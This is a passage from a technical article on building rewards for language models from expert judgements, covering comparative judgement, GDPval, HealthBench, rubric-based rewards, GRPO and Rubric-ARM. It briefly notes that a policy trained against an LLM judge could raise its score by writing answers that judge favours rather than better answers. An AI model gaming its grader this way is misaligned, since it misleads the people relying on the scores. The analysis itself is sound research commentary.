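Ratings and comparisons scored almost the same, provided the comparisons included how strong each preference was. Using strength as a weight makes a "much better" verdict count as much as three "slightly better" ones. But according to Lambert, almost everyone in practice reduces comparisons to a winner and a loser, and that method tied for the lowest score here. Training on both ratings and comparisons worked best, probably because they hold different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still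 consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The differences are small, and RewardBench measures skill at general chat, safety, mathematics and code. Some of its correct answers came from GPT-4. The annotators rated both answers before comparing them, so their comparisons may partly repeat their ratings. A lawyer who compared summaries without rating them might produce data that differs more from ratings.

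The annotators' raw comparisons had a weighted kappa of only 0.489, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs where these were still far apart or their average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, but much of that rise follows automatically from removing disagreement. The filtering removed roughly three pairs in ten, and these were the close calls, where an expert's taste would presumably matter most.

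A model trained to write out the annotators' reasons before naming a winner scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. The reasons were free-form comments on general questions, so a specialist's more structured reasons might help where these did not.

### Comparative judgement in schools

Education researchers have used paired comparisons to grade pupils' work for much longer than AI developers have used them to train chatbots. In *comparative judgement*, teachers read two essays and say which is better, without needing a mark scheme. A statistical model closely related to Bradley–Terry then turns their choices into a ranking. The researcher most associated with the method is Alastair Pollitt, who wrote the 2004 conference paper "Let's stop marking exams".

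In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 essays on physical geography. There are 158,766 possible pairs of these essays, and most would add little information because the better essay is obvious. The adaptive method estimates each essay's quality as the judgements come in and uses the estimates to choose informative pairs. The final ranking had a reliability of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, higher than conventional marking usually achieves.

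Researchers usually calculate this reliability as 1 − (average squared error of the scores) / (variance of the scores). The result is high when the essays' scores are spread widely compared with the uncertainty in each score. In 2015, Tom Bramley of the exam research body Cambridge Assessment objected, based on simulations, that adaptive pairing can create that spread by itself.

If all the essays were equally good and every judgement were a coin toss, some essays would still win all of their first few comparisons by luck and get high scores. An adaptive program would then pair them mainly with other lucky winners. They would win about half of those comparisons, as the model predicts for good essays facing other good essays, so their scores would stay high. With random pairing, they would meet ordinary essays, and winning only half the time would bring their scores back towards the middle.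 Adaptive pairing can therefore preserve score differences that came from early luck, and the reliability formula counts them as real differences in quality.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, presented this criticism of adaptive comparative judgement at a European assessment conference. Wheadon worked for No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, so the criticism came partly from people who use the method. Bramley later tested for the problem on real English essays from GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at about 16. He compared adaptive with non-adaptive pairing, and had judges compare every possible pair in a subset of the essays to get a scale that the choice of pairs could not distort.

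Pollitt replied in 2015 with a paper on how to simulate the method validly. The later *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* says the method has been used successfully but accepts that the adaptive part of the algorithm had a problem under certain conditions. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive in response, and that No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. The paper notes that both gave up an advantage of adaptive pairing, which gets more information from each judgement and can reach the same reliability with fewer judgements.

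The objection applies to adaptive pairing, not to comparative judgement with random pairs. Developers face a similar risk if they use a half-trained reward model to choose which pairs the lawyer sees, then use the same pairs to report the model's reliability. They can instead test the model on randomly chosen pairs set aside for testing.

### GDPval, a metric made of expert comparisons

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses the same kind of judgement to evaluate professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task comes with a human expert's response. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists legal briefs, engineering blueprints and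 nursing care plans as examples of the work involved.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with the human expert's without being told which was which. The metric is the share of comparisons that the AI system wins, with or without ties included. The best system in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The benchmark also excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, so it leaves out some of the work for which expert judgement is hardest to replace.

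Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if it favoured the AI system, 0 if it favoured the human and 0.5 for a tie, then calculated agreement as 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. Agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5. A grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%, because it would get half credit against every win or loss. Measured from that 50% baseline, the automated grader reached only about three-quarters of the experts' agreement with each other.

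The experts' 70.8% agreement with each other isn't a strict maximum for the automated grader either. Suppose there are no ties and each expert independently gives the profession's majority view about 82% of the time. Two such experts would agree about 71% of the time, but a grader that always gave the majority view would agree with each of them about 82% of the time. On those assumptions, the automated grader has much more room for improvement than it would if 70.8% were the maximum.

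The automated grader also agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because language models tend to favor their own answers. It could not grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because it had no internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from a professional's, so grading should become harder for both human experts and the automated grader as AI systems improve.

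A win or loss also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged its work usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% they judged GPT-5's work to be better. A policy trained only on wins and losses would receive the same penalty for a slightly thin memo as for one that recommended fraud.

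Appearance may affect the verdicts too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 14% on plain-text work, 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides, and suggests that layout impressed the graders. Plain-text tasks came from different occupations, which could also explain the gap. But Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that mostly told it to check its formatting. Some of that gain is fair, since formatting errors such as cut-off text make a slide worse.

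### GDPval in 2026

Scores rose quickly, from 70.9% for GPT-5.2 to the 83.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*. These figures include ties, whereas Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, shows only outright wins by default, with wins plus ties as an option. ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, put the latest models at about 80% in June and said that the grader may be human or automatic. A high score from an automatic grader is much weaker evidence of what professionals would think.

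Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but compares AI systems with each other, and a panel of judges replaces the professionals. The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess, which are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In late November Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, so it should beat the reference model, fixed at 1600, about 82% of the time. The next two systems were nine and ten points behind, well within the margins of error of about 26 points.

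Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on the previous version of GDPval-AA, even though Astra did better on several other benchmarks. On another test, which scores analysis and presentation separately, Astra had improved in analysis and got worse in presentation. If the GDPval-AA judges also respond to presentation, a single verdict per task could hide a real improvement in analysis.

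Tests of LLM judges against professionals are still small. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded GDPval tasks and agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 84%. Three LLM judges agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time.

The research firm SemiAnalysis also objected to GDPval's tasks in November because the prompts give the AI system every detail it needs, whereas professionals spend much of their time finding out what matters, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. SemiAnalysis was launching a rival benchmark, on which the best system completed 12% of the work. OpenAI has built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

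### How many judgements does it take?

A few comparisons give only a very imprecise estimate of the reward gap for any one pair. The standard error of that estimate is roughly 1 / √(n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of judgements and p is the share that A wins. In the example where A won three of four, the standard error is about 1.15, larger than the estimated gap of 1.10. Reducing it to 0.25 would take about 85 judgements of the same two summaries.

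Reward models need far fewer judgements per pair because they pool what they learn across prompts. Wang and colleagues trained theirs for general chat on 6,766 pairs. Including the pairs that were discarded, annotators must have judged about 10,000. At three to five judgements per pair, that is about 30,000 to 50,000 judgements. Adapting an existing reward model to one lawyer's taste might take fewer.

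Whether experts can supply that many pairs depends mainly on how long the work takes to read. Ranking five summaries every ten minutes, the lawyer could produce 6,766 pairs in about 113 hours, or three working weeks. These pairs would be less informative than 6,766 separate judgements, because a ranking can't contain a cycle and misreading one summary affects four pairs.

At the other extreme, Patwardhan and colleagues found that a professional took 109 minutes on average to grade a GDPval task for the first time, at a cost of $86 in median wages. At that rate, judging each of 6,766 pairs once would take more than 12,000 hours and cost about $580,000, somewhat more than the typical contract for preference data that Lambert describes. Testing just one AI system on GDPval required 1,980 comparisons, because three graders judged each of three attempts at 220 tasks.

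In narrow areas, developers can generate some comparisons automatically. Lambert's example is asking a model to describe the ocean with and without an instruction to use only lowercase letters. A program can check which answer followed the instruction and record it as the winner. The lawyer's firm could do the same with a word limit, so that she compares only the pairs that need a lawyer's judgement.

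Another way to save money is to hire non-specialists, which works well for some tasks. In 2008 Rion Snow and colleagues found that averaging about four labels from online workers matched a single expert at recognising emotions in news headlines. But when Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations in 2021, the resulting ranking of systems differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking. The professionals clearly preferred human translations, and some automatic metrics agreed with them better than the crowd did.

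Judges may need quite specific expertise. Whitehouse and Pollitt concluded from their work on geography essays that judges should be teaching at the level they are judging. Label quality also matters in general chat. Wang and colleagues report that 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on three older public datasets scored no more than 60% on the hard chat questions in RewardBench, while training on their own group's more carefully collected ratings raised the score to over 80%. Those ratings also came from contractors, so the improvement shows the value of careful collection rather than specialist knowledge.

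Collecting more labels from non-specialists averages out their random errors but not the mistakes they share. If a summary gives the right to terminate to the wrong party and most people without legal training miss the error, a thousand of their labels will produce a confident preference for the wrong summary.

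## How does a written rubric become a reward?

Training a reward model on comparisons requires only the lawyer's verdicts, but a rubric has to list her criteria so that an LLM judge can check each new summary against them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, clearly structured and independent of each other, and that a judge can check separately.

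To turn those checks into a reward, a developer gives each criterion j a weight w_j in points, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. The judge's mark c_j is 1 if the summary fits the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Then

score = (sum of w_j·c_j over all criteria) / (sum of the positive w_j).

The denominator is the most points a summary could earn, so a perfect summary scores 1 however many criteria its rubric has. The table shows a rubric the lawyer might write, along with a judge's marks for two summaries.

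| Criterion | Points | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States who can terminate and with how much notice | +5 | yes | yes |
| Gives the late-payment fee | +3 | no | yes |
| Fits on one page | +2 | yes | yes |
| Gives one party a right that belongs to the other | −6 | no | yes |
| Score | | 7/10 = 0.7 | (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4 |

Summary B covers everything the lawyer asked for but loses because of one mistake. If the penalty were 2 points instead of 6, it would score 0.8 and win. The ranking therefore depends on a number she has probably never needed in her work. Dawes found that experts are much better at choosing features than at combining them.

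### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this formula to medicine. It contains 5,000 conversations in which a patient or a health professional asks a language model for help, and the model being tested writes the next reply. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

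Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, reproduce a rubric for a question about a haemophilia patient whose joint is still bleeding after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. It has four criteria:

- The answer tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences (+10).
- The answer fails to tell the user to call for help (−10).
- The answer mentions fluid resuscitation (+7).
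- The answer gives a specific dose for replacing the missing clotting factor (+8).

An answer from their own company's medical assistant recommended fluids but gave no dose and never mentioned calling for help, so it scored (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12. The same answer would have scored 17/25, or 0.68, if it had advised calling for help at the top, and 7/25, or 0.28, if that advice had come further down. The physicians used two overlapping yes-or-no criteria to grade this one action at three levels.

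Studies that use the benchmark handle negative scores in different ways. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each answer's score to the range from 0 to 1, which turns −0.12 into 0. *InclusionMed* (2026), which used a later version of HealthBench, clips only the final average, so a harmful answer still lowers the average. The choice would matter more in training, because clipping every score would give a policy the same reward for a dangerous answer as for a useless one.

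*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that people set HealthBench's weights by hand without explaining why one criterion outranks another. Two physicians may therefore mean different things by five points, and dividing by the total doesn't correct for this.

### Checking the automated grader

Physicians can't mark every new answer, so GPT-4.1 does it, with a separate request for each criterion. OpenAI tested this grader on 29,511 response-criterion pairs, which physicians had marked 60,896 times in total. The test used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" marks that physicians agree with and the share of physicians' "met" marks that the grader reproduces. The score for "not met" is calculated the same way.

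Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that both count equally, even though most marks are "met". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 77% of the physicians' marks on this dataset are "met". A grader that always answered "met" would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases).

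But the test covered only the 34 consensus criteria. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. The test doesn't show whether such criteria are easier or harder to mark. They could be easier if the grader only has to check that a dose is given, or harder if it also has to know whether the dose is right.

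Other graders can come close. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which beat the average physician in three of HealthBench's seven themes and trailed physicians most on complex responses.

### What HealthBench Professional changed

In April 2026 OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own uses of AI, such as consultations, paperwork and medical research. It has 525 tasks, chosen from 15,079 conversations. At least three physicians reviewed each task over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the tasks come from physicians trying to make a model fail, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

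OpenAI also added a correction for length. Most criteria in a typical rubric give points for mentioning something, so a longer answer has more chances to score. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

adjusted score = s − c·(ℓ − 2000),

where s is the ordinary score, ℓ is the answer's length in characters and c is 0.0000294. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and one of 5,000 characters loses about 0.09, or 9 points on the usual scale of 100. KMed-31B, a medical model, averaged about 4,400 characters and lost about 7 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3,100 and lost about 3. The correction discourages padding, but it charges the same price for a useful paragraph as for a useless one.

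Physicians who answered the tasks themselves, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7. The base version of GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for AI models, which should have helped the physicians. The models may write better answers, or the rubrics may reward a completeness that a working doctor, writing to a colleague, would consider unnecessary. A blind comparison like the one in GDPval would help distinguish these explanations, because the judges could prefer a short answer without having to say why.

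Scores also depend on which model does the grading. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that their medical assistant scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The assistant gained 5 to 6 points, depending on the grader, just from seeing the whole conversation instead of the user's last message. The standard test program passed on only the last message, although 115 of the 525 tasks contain a follow-up question that makes little sense alone.

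### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train a model, whereas HealthBench's physicians wrote theirs to test models. The researchers, who were at Scale AI, started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. Experts had not written rubrics for these prompts, so an LLM wrote one for each from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged seven or eight criteria, which the LLM labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

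Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into one number. With *explicit aggregation*, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted sum, using weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. With *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer one grade from 1 to 10. The main baseline was the same kind of grade given without a rubric, called a Likert score. In a stronger baseline, the judge also saw the reference answer.

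Implicit aggregation did best. In the October 2025 version of the paper, it improves on the plain Likert score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. An earlier account on Scale AI's website reports a 28% improvement, from 24.9 to 31.9, on a subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. All these percentages are relative, so the 28% is a gain of 7 points out of 100.

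Another experiment shows where the improvement comes from. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations that did have physicians' rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had when it graded answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain Likert score) | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an LLM wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
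| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that an LLM wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good answer produced about two-thirds of the total gain. Physicians' rubrics did slightly worse than rubrics an LLM derived from reference answers, so at least in this experiment, an expert could have contributed by writing a reference answer instead of a list of criteria.

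The HealthBench scores may overstate the benefit of rubric training. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main HealthBench tests, so a policy could raise its score by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which gives an advantage to policies trained with rubrics. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has neither problem because its questions have known answers.

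The weights made little difference. Policies trained on rubrics without the importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with them, and removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. This resembles Dawes's finding that equal weights do as well as carefully chosen ones. Keeping only the essential criteria did lower the score, to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls had no effect because an LLM wrote them, and foreseeing how an answer will go wrong takes experience. A penalty written by a physician, such as −10 for failing to call for help, might matter more.

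### Why pass-or-fail rewards stall

Gunjal and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each output's score with its group's average. The size of the push that output i receives is its *advantage*,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The four contract summaries that scored 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.25, so their advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. The middle two therefore have little effect on training. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the policy for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original model.

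All the outputs in a group answer the same prompt, so they share a rubric and a denominator. The advantage depends only on differences within the group, so the denominator cancels out, and penalising a fault has the same effect as rewarding its absence. Clipping scores at zero does matter, because if every score in a group is negative, they all become zero and the differences between them are lost.

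A pass-or-fail reward has this problem constantly. If all eight outputs in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The same happens if all eight pass. When each output independently passes with probability p, the chance that a group of G outputs is useless in this way is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If a policy passes a prompt with probability p = 0.1, the chance that G = 8 sampled responses all pass or all fail is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At p = 0.5 it is under 1%. When all eight get the same result, a pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish between them, so training with it is least efficient on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always passes. A graded reward can rank eight failures and push the policy towards the least bad one.

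### Vanguard's pipeline

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used this argument to justify building a reward from about 100 expert judgements. They work at the investment company Vanguard, where an AI system answers questions by searching a large collection of documents. A small model first rewrites the user's question as a better search query. That model was the policy, and the researchers built its reward in four steps.

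First, an expert graded about 100 rewrites. The sample included rewrites that changed the question and rewrites that copied it, and their searches included both hits and misses. The expert gave each rewrite a grade of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the documents it retrieved answered the question, and explained the grade by scoring four qualities on the same scale.

Second, the researchers put those four qualities into a prompt for an LLM judge, each with a weight and a description of what earns 0, 1 or 2:

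- keeping the meaning of the question (0.35)
- keeping the names, dates and other key terms (0.25)
- adding specific terms that help the search (0.25)
- being a clean, single-line query (0.15)

A rewrite that earns 2, 1, 1 and 2 scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75.

Third, they checked that the judge's scores followed the expert's grades and separated good rewrites from weak ones. The paper describes these grades as held out, but according to its appendix, the examples in the judge's prompt came from the same 100 labels. The paper gives no figure for agreement between the judge and the expert. The evidence that the reward reproduces expert judgement is therefore thin, because this check was meant to provide it.

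Fourth, they trained the policy with GRPO on a blend of two scores,

R = a·R_retrieval + (1 − a)·R_rubric,

with a at 0.85, 0.70 or 0.55. The retrieval score is higher when passages containing the answer come near the top of the results. Suppose two rewrites both miss the answer, so that their retrieval scores are zero, and the judge gives them 0.75 and 0.25. With a = 0.70 their rewards are 0.225 and 0.075, so the policy can still learn that the first was better.

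The table gives the results on 9,000 test questions. Recall@3 is the share of questions for which at least one of the first three passages contains the answer, and MRR@3 also gives more credit when that passage ranks higher. The last column gives the share of groups in which the eight rewards were not all the same, as measured by Bansal and colleagues before training.

| Reward used in training | Recall@3 | MRR@3 | Groups with usable variance |
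|---|---|---|---|
| None (search with the original question) | 71.91% | 0.6296 | – |
| Pass or fail | 67.96% | 0.5885 | 6.5% |
| Retrieval score only | 71.94% | 0.6296 | 41.4% |
| Retrieval score and rubric (a = 0.85) | 74.00% | 0.6551 | 44.6% |

The headline gains of 6% in Recall@3 and 6.7% in MRR@3 are percentage points over a policy trained with the pass-or-fail reward. That policy is a weak baseline because it did worse than leaving the question as it was. The best rubric reward added 2.1 points of recall over the original question. The comparison with the pass-or-fail reward also wasn't quite fair, since the researchers replaced groups with no variance in reward when they trained on the graded rewards but not when they trained on the pass-or-fail one.

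Almost all the increase in usable groups, from 6.5% to about 44%, came from grading the retrieval results more finely, which didn't require an expert. With the retrieval score alone, 41.4% of groups had some variance, but the policy ended up no better than the original question. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so a trivial difference between eight outputs can produce advantages as large as those from an important one. The rubric added only about three points to the share of usable groups but accounts for the whole gain over the original question, so its content apparently mattered more than the extra variance.

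The 43% example also doesn't describe most of the stalled groups in these data. Under the pass-or-fail reward, all eight rewrites failed in about 18% of groups. If that figure and the 6.5% describe the same set of groups, then every rewrite succeeded in roughly three-quarters of them, so the task was often too easy to produce a signal.

Bansal and colleagues also had two LLM judges from other model families grade the final answers without seeing the rubric. Their average grade was 0.743 when the policy was trained on the retrieval score alone and about 0.755 when it was trained with the rubric, which suggests that the policy hadn't simply learned to score well with the judge used in training. The 2.1-point gain in recall, measured on 9,000 questions, is too large to be due to chance in which questions were tested, but Bansal and colleagues report only one training run per setting, and results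 can vary between runs.

The greater difficulty is that the experiment used no financial material. Training and testing both used Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions that people typed into Google, and the four criteria were a general-purpose set for the pilot. Most careful readers could tell whether a rewrite keeps the names in a question. The rubric never had to capture specialist knowledge, such as an adviser's knowledge that clients use the wrong word for a type of pension.

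Natural Questions also comes with correct answers, which the retrieval score needs because it checks whether a passage contains the known answer. Only the rubric half of the method works without a correct answer for each query, although Bansal and colleagues describe the whole method that way. A firm that wanted to repeat the training on its own documents would have to find or write correct answers to its own questions, and this experiment used 79,000 training questions.

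### One overall grade or many small ones?

Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rubric. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately (as Vanguard's does), and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no questions, as in HealthBench. They cite theory and experiments that favour small, checkable items over a single score, but note that atomic criteria suit tasks where a judge can verify facts or instructions one by one. The lawyer's sense that a summary is alarmist is harder to split into yes-or-no questions.

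RubricsTree, an evaluation system that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built at Google Research, provides some of the strongest evidence for atomic criteria. It scores a personal health assistant that answers questions using data from wearable sensors. A physician-led expert panel went through 4,000 real user queries and wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, arranged in a tree from broad abilities down to specific checks. For each query, an LLM works down the tree and keeps only the relevant branches.

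The weights come from the structure of the tree and are not set by hand. The top of the tree has a weight of 1, and each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it. If the tree splits into four abilities, each ability into five topics and each topic into three checks, then every check has a weight of 1/60 before the relevant branches are selected. This avoids the arbitrary points that *GAPS* criticises in HealthBench, but it makes a criterion's weight depend on how many others share its branch, so a vital safety check can count for less than a minor check in a branch with fewer checks.

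Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree's scores with those of six experts who had not helped to write the criteria. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores match, was 0.876 for RubricsTree and 0.291 for an existing system that rates answers against general principles. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement, was 0.787 for RubricsTree and 0.431 for the existing system. RubricsTree's kappa was 1.00 for questions about the user's health data but 0.657 for explanations, which have fewer facts to check. Using RubricsTree as a training reward raised the HealthBench scores of Qwen models by up to 66.7% in relative terms.

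The older system differed in both what it asked and how finely it divided the question, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of decomposition. The kappa measures agreement only on individual criteria, so an LLM and a physician could agree on every one even if the criteria omit whatever makes the physician prefer one answer overall.

HealthBench's grader checks each criterion in a separate request, which also prevents one mark from influencing another. That could happen if an LLM marked ten criteria in one reply, much as students who disliked Nisbett and Wilson's cold teacher also disliked his accent. The grader still reads the whole answer each time, so a confident tone could affect every mark.

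Gunjal and colleagues' results are more mixed. They took answers that physicians had approved, made worse versions of them, and had judges of different sizes score both. A rubric helped every judge pick the better answer, and helped small judges most. But their policies learned more when the judge combined the criteria itself than when a program added up the marks. Scale AI concludes that a capable judge's overall assessment is more trustworthy than a formula. That seems to contradict Dawes's results, but he compared formulas with tired or inconsistent humans, while the formula here used weights that an LLM had assigned to criteria of uneven quality. A judge that sees the whole list can ignore a bad criterion, but developers can then no longer trace a low reward to the criterion that caused it.

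### What a weighted sum cannot express

Some faults should outweigh everything else. A client can't use a summary that gives a right to the wrong party, however complete it is. In the rubric at the start of this section, Summary B makes that mistake and still scores 0.4, higher than the 0.2 for a summary that does nothing except fit on one page. The lawyer could fix this by raising the penalty from 6 points to 20. HealthBench's physicians couldn't set a penalty that large because the scale stops at −10, so in a long rubric other points can make up for the worst possible mistake.

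Other benchmarks use stricter rules. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, counts a case as a success only if the answer passes every check. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. These rules suit final evaluation better than training, because they bring back the pass-or-fail problem. A policy that meets each of ten criteria 80% of the time, independently of the others, meets all ten only 11% of the time. If reward required all ten, every answer would fail in about 40% of groups of eight, and those groups would produce no signal.

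Vanguard's retrieval score uses multiplication as a compromise. A program multiplies the score by a number between 0.4 and 1, depending on how many of the question's words and names remain in the rewrite. A rewrite that drops them can therefore lose up to 60% of its retrieval score, however good its results are, but the reward still has many possible values.

A weighted sum of criteria can fail when the value of one feature depends on another. Suppose the lawyer likes a summary that uses technical terms and includes a glossary, and likes one with neither just as much. She dislikes terms without a glossary, because the client won't understand them, and a glossary without terms, because it is clutter. No weights can reproduce these preferences. If terms are worth t points and a glossary g, the two summaries she likes score t + g and 0, and the two she dislikes score t and g. Each pair totals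 t + g, so the summaries she likes can't both score higher than the ones she dislikes. She could fix the rubric by adding a criterion for the combination, such as "explains the technical terms it uses and no others", but only if she realises she has been judging by it.

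## Can the criteria be learned from judgements instead of written down?

If the lawyer never noticed her rule about glossaries, she would leave it out of her rubric, but her rankings would still reflect it. Several research groups have therefore had a language model infer the criteria from people's verdicts.

In policy capturing, a researcher has to list the cues first. A reward model returns only a number, so the lawyer can't see what it rewards. A language model can propose cues in words, and the recorded verdicts show which proposals are useful.

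*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a simple version for outputs such as images. A model is given a prompt and two outputs, is told which one people preferred, and explains the preference as a list of yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion must make sense to a judge who sees only one output. Later steps verify and organise the list. The criteria still come from a model that already knew the winner, so they may be plausible without being the reasons people preferred it.

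### Training a model to write rubrics

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, reward a rubric for leading to the right verdict, however plausible it sounds. Their system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two language models with 8 billion parameters each. The *rubric generator* reads a prompt and writes criteria for answering it. The *judge* reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers, comments on each criterion and picks a winner. Each training example includes a recorded human or AI preference between the two answers. Training has four steps:

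1. Both models learn the basic task by imitating synthetic rubrics and judgements.
2. The researchers freeze the generator and train the judge. The judge earns a point when its verdict matches the recorded preference, plus a bonus for addressing every criterion.
3. They freeze the judge and train the generator. It writes six rubrics for each prompt, and the judge uses each one to pick a winner. A rubric earns 1 if the verdict matches the recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't.
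4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, for three rounds in total.

Suppose the lawyer preferred summary A, and four of the six rubrics lead the judge to choose A. Under GRPO, those four get an advantage of about 0.7 each and the other two get −1.4, so the generator becomes more likely to write rubrics like the four. The generator sees only the prompt, so it has to predict what will matter and can't just describe the winning summary.

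If the rubric generator and the judge changed at once, the same rubric could get a reward of 1 early in training and 0 later because the judge had changed. Xu and colleagues also show that, under a condition they consider mild, the generator's updates are noisier than the judge's. With a fixed rubric, the noise in the judge's updates depends only on p(1 − p), where p is the judge's chance of being right. The generator's updates have a similar source of noise, plus noise from differences between rubrics. Xu and colleagues therefore train the judge first. Reversing the order lowered the average score on ten tests from 74.8 to 72.4, although most of the drop came from one test of precise instruction-following.

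| System | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| The same 8-billion-parameter model, prompted to write a rubric and judge | 58.9 |
| Rubric-RM (generator and judge trained separately, by imitation) | 70.1 |
| RM-R1 (a reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters) | 74.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 |
| Rubric-ARM, majority vote of five judges | 76.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5 |

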